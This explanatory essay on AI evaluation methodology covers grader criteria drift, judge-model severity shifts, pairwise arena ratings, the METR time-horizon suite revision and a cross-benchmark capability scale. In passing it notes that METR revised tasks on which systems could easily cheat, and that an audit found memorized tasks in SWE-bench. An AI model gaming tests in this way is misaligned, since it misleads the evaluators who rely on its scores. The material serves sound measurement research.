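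A grader's interpretation of a criterion can also change. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift" after watching nine software practitioners evaluate a language model's outputs. The model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The practitioners used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, let them mark outputs as good or bad, and selected automatic checks that matched their marks.

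The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, and grading changed those criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the entities being proper nouns was enough. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

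Reinterpreting a criterion, unlike adding one, may not change the rubric's text. For example, scores rise if graders start to read "all" as "most". Trend scoring and a log of rulings on borderline cases would both detect this, and the log would also show what had changed.

Severity drift is an error, but criteria drift may be an improvement, because people often discover what they want by seeing what they get. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever fully settle, since new outputs keep raising new questions, but their sessions were too short to test this. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that domain experts and lay users changed their criteria as they reviewed outputs. Some earlier themes became less common at that stage, possibly because the examples narrowed people's attention. It is therefore unclear how much of the change is genuine drift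 and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs shown.

A team can partly test this by applying a revised criterion to outputs from systems that the people who wrote it haven't seen. In either case, once the team settles on a new reading, it needs to regrade the earlier outputs under that reading before comparing scores.

### How much judge models differ

A new version of a judge model can change scores far more than the human drift described above. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation, so a team that chose its judge by correlation alone would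 not see the difference in severity.

Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays from four sets. The gap between the most lenient and the most severe model was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained humans on each set differed by about 1%. The spread among models was still 8 to 15 times the spread among humans in a comparison that allowed for 11 graders naturally spanning a wider range than two.

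The study included five changes from an older model to a newer one:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer models were not consistently stricter or more lenient, so a team can't predict the direction of a shift, but it can often measure the shift with few essays. Regrading 20 stored essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, in Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

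Sunkavalli also tested a correction based on 100 human-scored essays. On average, it removed almost all of the false 133-point decline, though the error left after any one correction varied with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. But the typical error on a single essay, averaged over all the judges, fell only from 191 points to 160. The correction therefore works much better for averages than for decisions about individual responses.

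A constant correction can fail even for averages if a grader's severity depends on the quality of the response. On two of the four English sets, the judges became harsher relative to the humans as the essays got better, while on another set they became more lenient. An offset estimated from last year's weaker responses could be wrong for this year's stronger ones.

The wording of the rubric also matters. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe hardly changed. The reported correlation corresponds to about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapping places, compared with about 12 of 55 for the English rubric. A paraphrase can therefore make one judge stricter and another more lenient, so an adjustment measured under the old wording may not hold under the new one.

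In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu ran the complementary test, keeping the rubrics fixed and altering the responses. Reversing the meaning of sentences sharply lowered scores on two rubric-based benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to involve over 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter. A team can run the same test whenever it changes the judge, to check that the new judge still detects basic faults.

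### Judges grading stronger systems

An unchanged judge can also become less accurate when the responses it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods. For each mathematics problem, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same system and had to pick the correct one. The answers came from a weaker group of systems, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger and mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%.

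All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could arise because a strong system's mistakes are harder to spot. Outdated training also explains some of it, since judges trained on the stronger group's answers beat the older judges on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges also did well on the weaker group's answers, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the older judges.

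This favors replacing an old judge with a newer one and regrading everything, rather than keeping the old judge for continuity. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on problems that had not appeared in their training, so a benchmark that adds tasks should recheck its judge at the same time. These were small specialized judges, and the "strong" systems are weak by current standards, so the exact losses may not apply to a frontier model that grades from instructions alone.

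Even a judge with constant error rates distorts measured progress. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the responses that meet a criterion and wrongly passes 10% of those that don't. A system that truly meets the criterion half the time will score 52.5%, and one that meets it 95% of the time will score 90.75%, so a real gain of 45 points is measured as about 38. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the point at which the bias changes sign. In this example, the judge overstates the scores of systems that meet the criterion less than about 67% of the time and understates the scores of those above that level. Even a perfect system would score only 95%.

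If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the measured rate by subtracting 0.10 and dividing the result by 0.85. It has to estimate the error rates from responses that humans have graded, and the results of Singh and colleagues suggest estimating them again for each generation of systems.

### Judges no more accurate than the systems

How far a judge model can reduce the need for human grading is the subject of Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They consider a method in which a judge grades a large number of responses and experts grade a small random sample. The average difference between judge and experts on that sample serves to correct the judge's overall score. In the best case, this multiplies the value of the expert verdicts by:

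1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge's rate of correct verdicts is no higher than the success rate of the system it grades, then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, can't exceed one half. Such a judge can at best halve the number of expert verdicts needed, however many responses it grades.

The formula also shows how a judge loses value as systems improve. Take a judge that gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the response meets the criterion. The table shows how many expert verdicts would match the precision of 1,000 expert verdicts without a judge:

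| Share of criteria the system truly meets | Expert verdicts needed with the judge's help |
|---|---|
| 50% | 360 |
| 90% | 610 |
| 98% | 880 |

The judge is equally accurate in each row, but when almost every response is good, most of the responses it marks as failures are actually good.

Without correction, a judge weaker than the systems it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its answers as the key. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, for 85 correct answers, and system B gets the same 80 plus 10 more, for 90. The judge marks their extra correct answers wrong and their remaining errors right, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better.

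In experiments with MMLU and MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot responses, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's binary verdicts rarely even doubled the value of expert ones. The exception was a leading model judging a far weaker one. The proof also allows a more important exception, for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. For example, a judge doesn't need to be able to find the housebound codes on a medical form if the criterion lists them. With a judge that is right 99% of the time, the number of expert verdicts needed falls from the 610 in the table to about 100.

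A good rubric lets a judge grade systems more capable than itself, because the experts who wrote the criteria have already decided what a good response must contain. A rubric helps less when the criteria require judgment, such as whether a response correctly explains what a missing field means for the client.

For those criteria, a team may still need experts, who are hard to keep available. *EuroExec* (2026) had experts grade frontier models on decisions that European executives face, and considers human evaluation the best method for such open-ended tasks. It acknowledges that another panel would have produced different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes less feasible as the organization loses access to the original experts, and would eventually require repeating the whole study. A linkage set could help if the original experts' scores and the graded responses remain on file. A new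 panel can then grade some of the same responses to show how its standard differs from the original panel's.

### Regrading stored outputs

AI evaluators have an advantage over most exam boards, which can afford to rescore only a sample of old scripts. They can store every output and have each new judge regrade the whole collection. In this example, a team has two judges grade two years' outputs on a 20-criterion rubric:

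| Average score | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's outputs | 12 | 10 |
| This year's outputs | 17 | 16 |

If the team compared last year's published 12 with this year's 16 from the new judge, it would report a gain of 4 points. Using the same judge for both years gives a larger gain, 5 points with the old judge and 6 with the new one. The new judge scores the older outputs 2 points lower than the old judge does, but the newer ones only 1 point lower, so adding 2 points to all its scores would overcorrect the newer ones.

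The many-facet model explains the pattern. If all the criteria are equally difficult, a new judge that is 0.4 units more severe would turn a 12 into about 10 and a 17 into about 16, because the same change in severity moves scores less near the ceiling. The team could report ability estimates with the judge's severity removed, or simply publish the new judge's scores for both years.

The second option still works if the old judge is no longer available. This is a real risk, since a provider withdrew access to one of the 12 models during Sunkavalli's study. The team must also have kept everything the judge needs, including any files the system produced and the exact rubric and instructions.

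Regrading reveals differences between judges, but not errors they share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the biases of five judge models from four families. Three were biased toward longer answers, one was biased toward shorter ones, and one was nearly neutral, so switching judges could shift scores, and regrading would expose the shift. All five also had a style bias, though its strength varied widely. If a new generation of systems adopted the favored style, its scores would rise under all five judges.

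Moving to a stronger judge may not help, because *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found serious biases even in strong models. In Sunkavalli's English data, all 11 judges graded more harshly than the trained humans on all four sets, so comparing the judges only with each other would not have revealed the harshness.

Detecting an error that judges share requires an outside reference, usually a sample graded by humans. The sample should include recent outputs, because older ones can't show how judges handle behavior that only new systems produce. Human grades also help avoid "correcting" a preference that humans share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove the effect of length from judges' rankings. On one set of summaries, humans also rated longer ones higher, and the correction lowered the share of the best summaries that the ranking recovered, from 0.52 to 0.43.

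### Pairwise comparison

A grader can choose the better of two responses instead of scoring them one at a time. Some schools assess writing with a method like this, called comparative judgment. Teachers compare many pairs of scripts, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. Public AI arenas compare language models in a similar way. A visitor enters a request, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one.

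A common model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that system A beats system B as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB)))

The formula has no term for a grader's severity. If a stricter grader marks both responses down by the same amount, the effect cancels out. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) accordingly predicted that absolute scores would fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge changes. A preference for length or style does not cancel out, because it favors one response over the other. Comparison also does not stop a judge from becoming outdated, since all the judges that Singh and colleagues tested made pairwise choices.

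Pairwise ratings also have no maximum. Two responses that both score 20 out of 20 can still differ, and a grader who sees them side by side may notice the difference. A system that wins 90% of its comparisons against an opponent is rated 2.2 units higher, and a later system can be rated 2.2 units above that one. In practice, the grader's ability to tell responses apart limits how far the ratings can spread. When the grader can't see a difference, the votes are random and the ratings end up close together.

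Arena ratings have no fixed zero, which is a more serious weakness for tracking progress. Arenas set the level of their ratings by convention. Suppose the best system in last year's arena and the best in this year's both had a rating of 1,100, but no system took part in both years. We couldn't tell from the ratings which was better. If one system had taken part in both years and its rating had fallen from 1,100 to 900, the new scale would be 200 points lower than the old one, and this year's leader would have had a rating of 1,300 on last year's scale.

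This link assumes that the common system hasn't changed and that voters want the same things as before. If they start asking harder questions or grow tired of long answers, the gaps between systems will change even if the systems don't. A school can avoid part of this problem by including some of last year's scripts in this year's comparisons. A team with fixed tasks can do the same with stored outputs, which can't change. A public arena has to keep old systems running instead, because its voters keep writing new requests.

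A fixed opponent eventually becomes too weak to separate improving systems. A system 4 units better than the opponent wins 98% of the time and one 5 units better wins 99.3%, so telling the two systems apart takes a very large number of comparisons. The team needs opponents at intermediate levels, just as it needs anchors of intermediate difficulty. A chain of comparisons has to connect all the systems, but the team doesn't need to compare every pair, which would mean 4,950 pairings for 100 systems.

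Pairwise results also don't show whether the better response is good enough to use. Two responses to the medical-form request might both omit a housebound code, and one would still win.

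## Re-running old systems: how METR changed its task suite

A system that takes part in an arena in two different years can link the ratings from both. Evaluators can link two versions of a rubric or task suite in the same way, by running the same AI systems, called anchor systems, on both versions. Suppose three anchor systems have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old version's scale and −2, −1 and 0 on the new version's. Adding 2 to every ability and difficulty from the new version puts them on the old scale, even if the two versions share no items.

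Schools can rarely do this, because a student who took last year's exam has since had a year of teaching and may remember the questions. A released language model keeps the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Anchor systems also avoid the problem of leaked anchor items, because a system whose training ended before a task existed can't have memorized it, and a later leak doesn't change that system's results.

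The link fails if providers have withdrawn or changed the old systems. An old model may also not work with the current scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. If the evaluator adapts the scaffold for that model, the two versions no longer run under the same conditions.

Even an available system may be too weak or too strong to help. In the earlier example, a rubric with 20 criteria of difficulty 0 was replaced by one with 20 criteria of difficulty 3. A system at ability 3 often gets a perfect score on the old rubric. A system at ability 0 is just as likely to score zero on the new one, which gives only an upper bound on its ability. A system at 1.5 averages about 16 points on the old rubric and 4 on the new one, and its scores give an estimate of the shift between them with about half the error variance of an estimate from either of the other two systems. The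 best anchor systems therefore have abilities between the difficulty levels of the two versions.

### Human time as a yardstick

The nonprofit evaluator METR has the best-documented case of re-running old systems. Its main measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR fits this curve to each system's results:

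P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and β = 1, a system has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a 2-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

This is close to the two-parameter model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that each system, rather than each item, has its own slope. More importantly, the difficulties come from how long people take. An ordinary item response model can't estimate a new item's difficulty until some systems have attempted it, but METR can place a new task on the scale as soon as it knows how long the task takes a person. In principle, METR could replace every task without anchors, provided that tasks of the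 same length are about equally hard for AI systems.

To time a task, METR usually pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people average about five years of relevant experience but are new to the project, so a 2-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in 2 hours than to what an experienced member of the team could. When METR lacks a reliable measured time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The horizon does not measure how long the AI system works. On tasks it completes, the system is typically several times faster than a person.

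The choice of people for the human baseline affects the measured horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and finds it useful for ranking models, but describes the horizons as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the human baseline. Two suites with different baselines can give the same system different horizons, even though both are expressed in hours.

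### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, which grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a system could easily cheat. If all the revised tasks came from the old suite, 102 tasks carried over unchanged, or 45% of the new one. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of them.

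METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems that had horizons on version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the leading systems to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR's comparison lists both horizons for seven systems:

| System | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
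| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven systems rank in the same order by horizon on both versions, but they are further apart on version 1.1. The standard deviation of their log horizons is 1.27 times as large as on version 1.0.

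The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises the implied growth from 4.6 to 6.9 times a year. Stretching the old scale by a factor of 1.27 would, on its own, reduce 165 days to 130. The two trends cover mostly the same systems with the same release dates, so the change reflects the measurement rather than any new advance in AI. The factor depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4 and is only 1.06 among the other five systems.

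Readers could easily miss this. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, told AI-watchers that the most relevant news in the update was that estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster". That is accurate, but someone who saw only the new chart might conclude that AI development itself had sped up in January.

The anchor systems also allow a rough conversion of scores for systems that METR didn't re-run. Linear equating on the logarithms converts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes on version 1.0 to about 233 minutes on version 1.1. But the same method predicts 446 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which measured 320. With so few anchor systems and errors of that size, the conversion can indicate that the scale stretched overall, but it can't replace a new measurement.

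For the trend since 2019, METR combined its new estimates with the version 1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because reusing the old values kept the earliest points fixed. If the new tasks had lowered those values as they lowered GPT-4's, the trend line would have been steeper.

### Separating the software from the tasks

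METR had changed its software at the same time, moving from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Either change could have moved the scores. METR therefore ran three systems on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software, which gave these horizons in minutes:

| System | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
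| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

NAEP used a similar design in 1988, when it gave students from the same year two versions of its reading test. In METR's comparison, switching software made little difference on the new tasks. On the old ones, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR suggests that Vivaria's scaffold suited them slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR tested only on the old tasks, scored 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with the other software, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

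METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes in version 1.1. That seems right for the trend, because the effects partly cancel out, but the software can matter more for a single system. On the old tasks, changing the software lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes, not much less than the 22 minutes that the new tasks added under the old software. A team that changes its scaffold should run several anchor systems, because a correction based on only one could be misleading for the others.

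### Linking without a fixed specification

METR attributes the remaining change to the new tasks, which it says probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It calls this a natural result of adding tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria", and thinks the better suite justifies a slight change in the quantity it estimates.

The time a task takes people leaves much of its difficulty for AI unexplained, so a model's time horizon can depend on which tasks are in the suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. It would have a longer horizon on a suite with more of the tasks it always succeeds on.

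For example, suppose 2-hour tasks come in two kinds, optimizing code and debugging it, and a system succeeds on 70% of the first and 30% of the second. If a suite has equal numbers of each kind, the system's horizon is 2 hours. If three-quarters of the tasks involve optimization, and success falls with length at the rate in the earlier example (β = 1), the horizon rises to about 3.2 hours, even though the system is the same and the human times can all be correct. Another system that is equally good at both kinds would have the same horizon on both suites, so no single formula could convert horizons from one suite to the other for both systems.

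Exam boards limit this problem with a test specification, which fixes how many items of each type a version must have. For METR's suite, a specification could set the number of tasks for each combination of length, field and type of work, and how many tasks need a measured human completion time. New tasks would then have the same mix of these features as the ones they replaced. METR says it learned from the update that it is important to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

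Results from anchor systems can show that the scale has changed, but not which version is right. A team can choose the new version because its tasks are better, as METR did, and should then draw the trend only from systems it has run on that version. It can also keep a second series using only the unchanged tasks. For METR, 102 tasks would be enough to show whether the estimated growth rose on those tasks too, though they would include fewer of the long tasks needed to measure the newest systems.

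### The suite runs short of hard tasks

Version 1.1 was already close to saturation when it came out. Only weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than 12 times the lower, compared with about 4 times for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra adds that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

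When few tasks are hard enough to stop a system, its horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. In a research note from March 2026, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. The actual results include occasional failures on very easy tasks, which the curve can fit only by sloping gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply.

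The note tests several other reasonable choices:

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent systems |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading systems, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

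METR had also just fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. The fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

Leaving out the public tasks is a check for leaks, like comparing published and private anchors. It cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and the model does well on similar optimization tasks elsewhere. METR suspects the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. The public and private tasks weren't matched for content, so the comparison can't establish whether the public tasks leaked.

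The note treats the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then, new systems were no longer good anchors for linking this suite to a harder one, because the old tasks did not measure their ability well enough.

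### Whether an hour means the same thing throughout the scale

METR's curve assumes that multiplying the human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their procedure amounts to three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each system from the AI results, using an item response model.
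2. Fit a flexible curve that relates the human times to those difficulties.
3. Convert each system's ability into the human time at which it has an even chance of success.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat stretch, a task that takes people ten times as long is barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible models also predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight-line model did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

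This may help explain why the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 moved so much in January. All four estimates lie between 3 and 9 minutes, a range where human time is a weak predictor of difficulty. A modest change in the mix of tasks could shift the horizon by a large percentage without reflecting much difference in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities themselves, rescaled to compare with METR's published horizons, and the two sets of numbers were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's chart can therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The reanalysis doesn't undermine the exponential trend, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

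Their data also show that repeated runs of an anchor system on the same task add less information than the number of runs suggests. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. A team with a limited budget would therefore often do better to add tasks than to repeat runs.

METR's analysis also treats each human time as exact, although people differ and some tasks have only an estimate. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the results. Doing so widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.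 Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects every task by the same factor doesn't alter it. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose horizons rose from 1 hour to 16 hours over 524 days, or four doublings of 131 days each. If METR had given its longest tasks to unusually fast people, and typical professionals would have needed 32 hours instead of 16, there would have been five doublings of about 105 days each. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that the public data can't test.

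The finding of rapid exponential growth on this kind of task holds up under all these checks, and so does the order of systems whose horizons are far apart. On this evidence, a 12-hour horizon is only a rough figure. The fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days isn't good evidence that AI progress sped up, because the tasks changed too.

### Longer tasks

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR's range for the doubling time on version 1.1 since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, so a new estimate within that range would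 be weak evidence that growth had sped up.

Human time links the old and new tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR scores each task's difficulty by how long human testers took. This measure also works for tasks that older systems could never do, which is a major advantage over anchor systems. But it applies the old relationship between human time and AI difficulty to a range where that relationship may differ. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the curve could turn flat or steep for longer tasks, and that checks based on a straight line wouldn't detect the change.

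Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a project that takes one person several months often consists of smaller pieces that different people could do in parallel. If an AI system can complete the pieces and keep good records, making the project longer may not make it much harder. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a project well can itself take months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

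Running systems of intermediate ability on both groups of tasks would test the link directly. If a system had a horizon of 10 hours on the old tasks and 5 hours on the new ones, a trend that switched from the old tasks to the new ones would understate growth by one doubling. The comparison works best with systems that fail a fair number of tasks in each group, so evaluators need to test them before their providers withdraw them.

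Timing people is also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Estimating the times is cheaper but imprecise. METR's March note found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest.

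The November update also included open-ended work, on which systems did worse. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks need human judgment to grade, so a time horizon based on automatic scoring doesn't cover them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work is very large. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons are 33 times what OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times what Google reports. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the METR-style figures from other benchmark scores. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across types of work, so a 33-fold gap doesn't contradict its measurements.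 But the slower growth is a serious objection to using METR's trend to forecast when AI will be able to do a company's research.

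## One ability scale across many benchmarks

METR's scale can include tasks of any length, but someone has to time people on each new task. Another approach takes less work because it uses scores that developers and evaluators have published. If enough systems have scores on several benchmarks, a statistical model can estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each system's capability on one scale.

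Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the two-parameter model applied to percentage scores on whole benchmarks instead of verdicts on single items. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply once systems reach that level.

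Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The zero is arbitrary, as on any item response scale. The unit is also arbitrary, because stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match doesn't change any predictions. They fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The leading systems have gained about 0.55 units a year since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

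### Shared systems as anchors

WinoGrande sets the zero and the unit, but it doesn't link the other benchmarks to one another. Systems with scores on more than one benchmark do that. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0:

| System | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | none | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
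| Recent | none | 73% | 4 |

The early and recent systems have no benchmark in common, but the middle system connects them because it has scores on both benchmarks. Its 88% on the old benchmark gives it a capability of 2. It scored 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the system's capability, at 3. The recent system scored 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4.

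The middle system is an anchor system, so an error in its score spreads to other estimates, as an error in an anchor item does. If the old benchmark had leaked into the middle system's training data and raised its score to 95%, its capability would be estimated at 2.9 and the recent system's at 4.9. Without the middle system, any value for the recent system's capability would fit the scores, provided the new benchmark's difficulty moved with it. A real fit also has to estimate the slope of each new benchmark, which takes at least two linking systems of different capability. Ho and colleagues therefore left out systems scored on three or fewer benchmarks.

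Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates continuously and rescales to make the numbers easier to read. Because each fit estimates all the systems and benchmarks together, new scores can change the estimates for old systems.

The claim that AI capability rises by a steady amount each year on such a scale rests on four assumptions:

- One number describes a system's capability.
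- A benchmark is equally hard for all systems of the same capability.
- Enough systems have scores on several benchmarks to link them.
- Equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability.

### One number for capability

A single number for a model's ability predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. It explains 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Individual predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

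Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on multimodal tasks. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of much the same data, which found that two numbers explain most of the variation. The first is close to their capability score. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is high for systems that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

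Specialization may not fully explain the results on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests and traces of memorized tasks in that benchmark, and these problems may not affect every developer's systems equally. Either way, the mix of benchmarks influences the ranking. Adding five coding benchmarks to the pool would raise Claude models relative to Gemini models, even if no system changed.

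Tests on individual questions also show that a single ability doesn't capture everything. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that a statistical model with one general ability and three further ones predicted performance on unseen tasks better than a model with one ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, got better results from a separate scale for each of six benchmarks than from a single scale or a multidimensional one covering all six. There seems to be a strong general factor, but it is a poor guide to how a particular system will perform on a particular kind of work.

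### The same difficulty for every system

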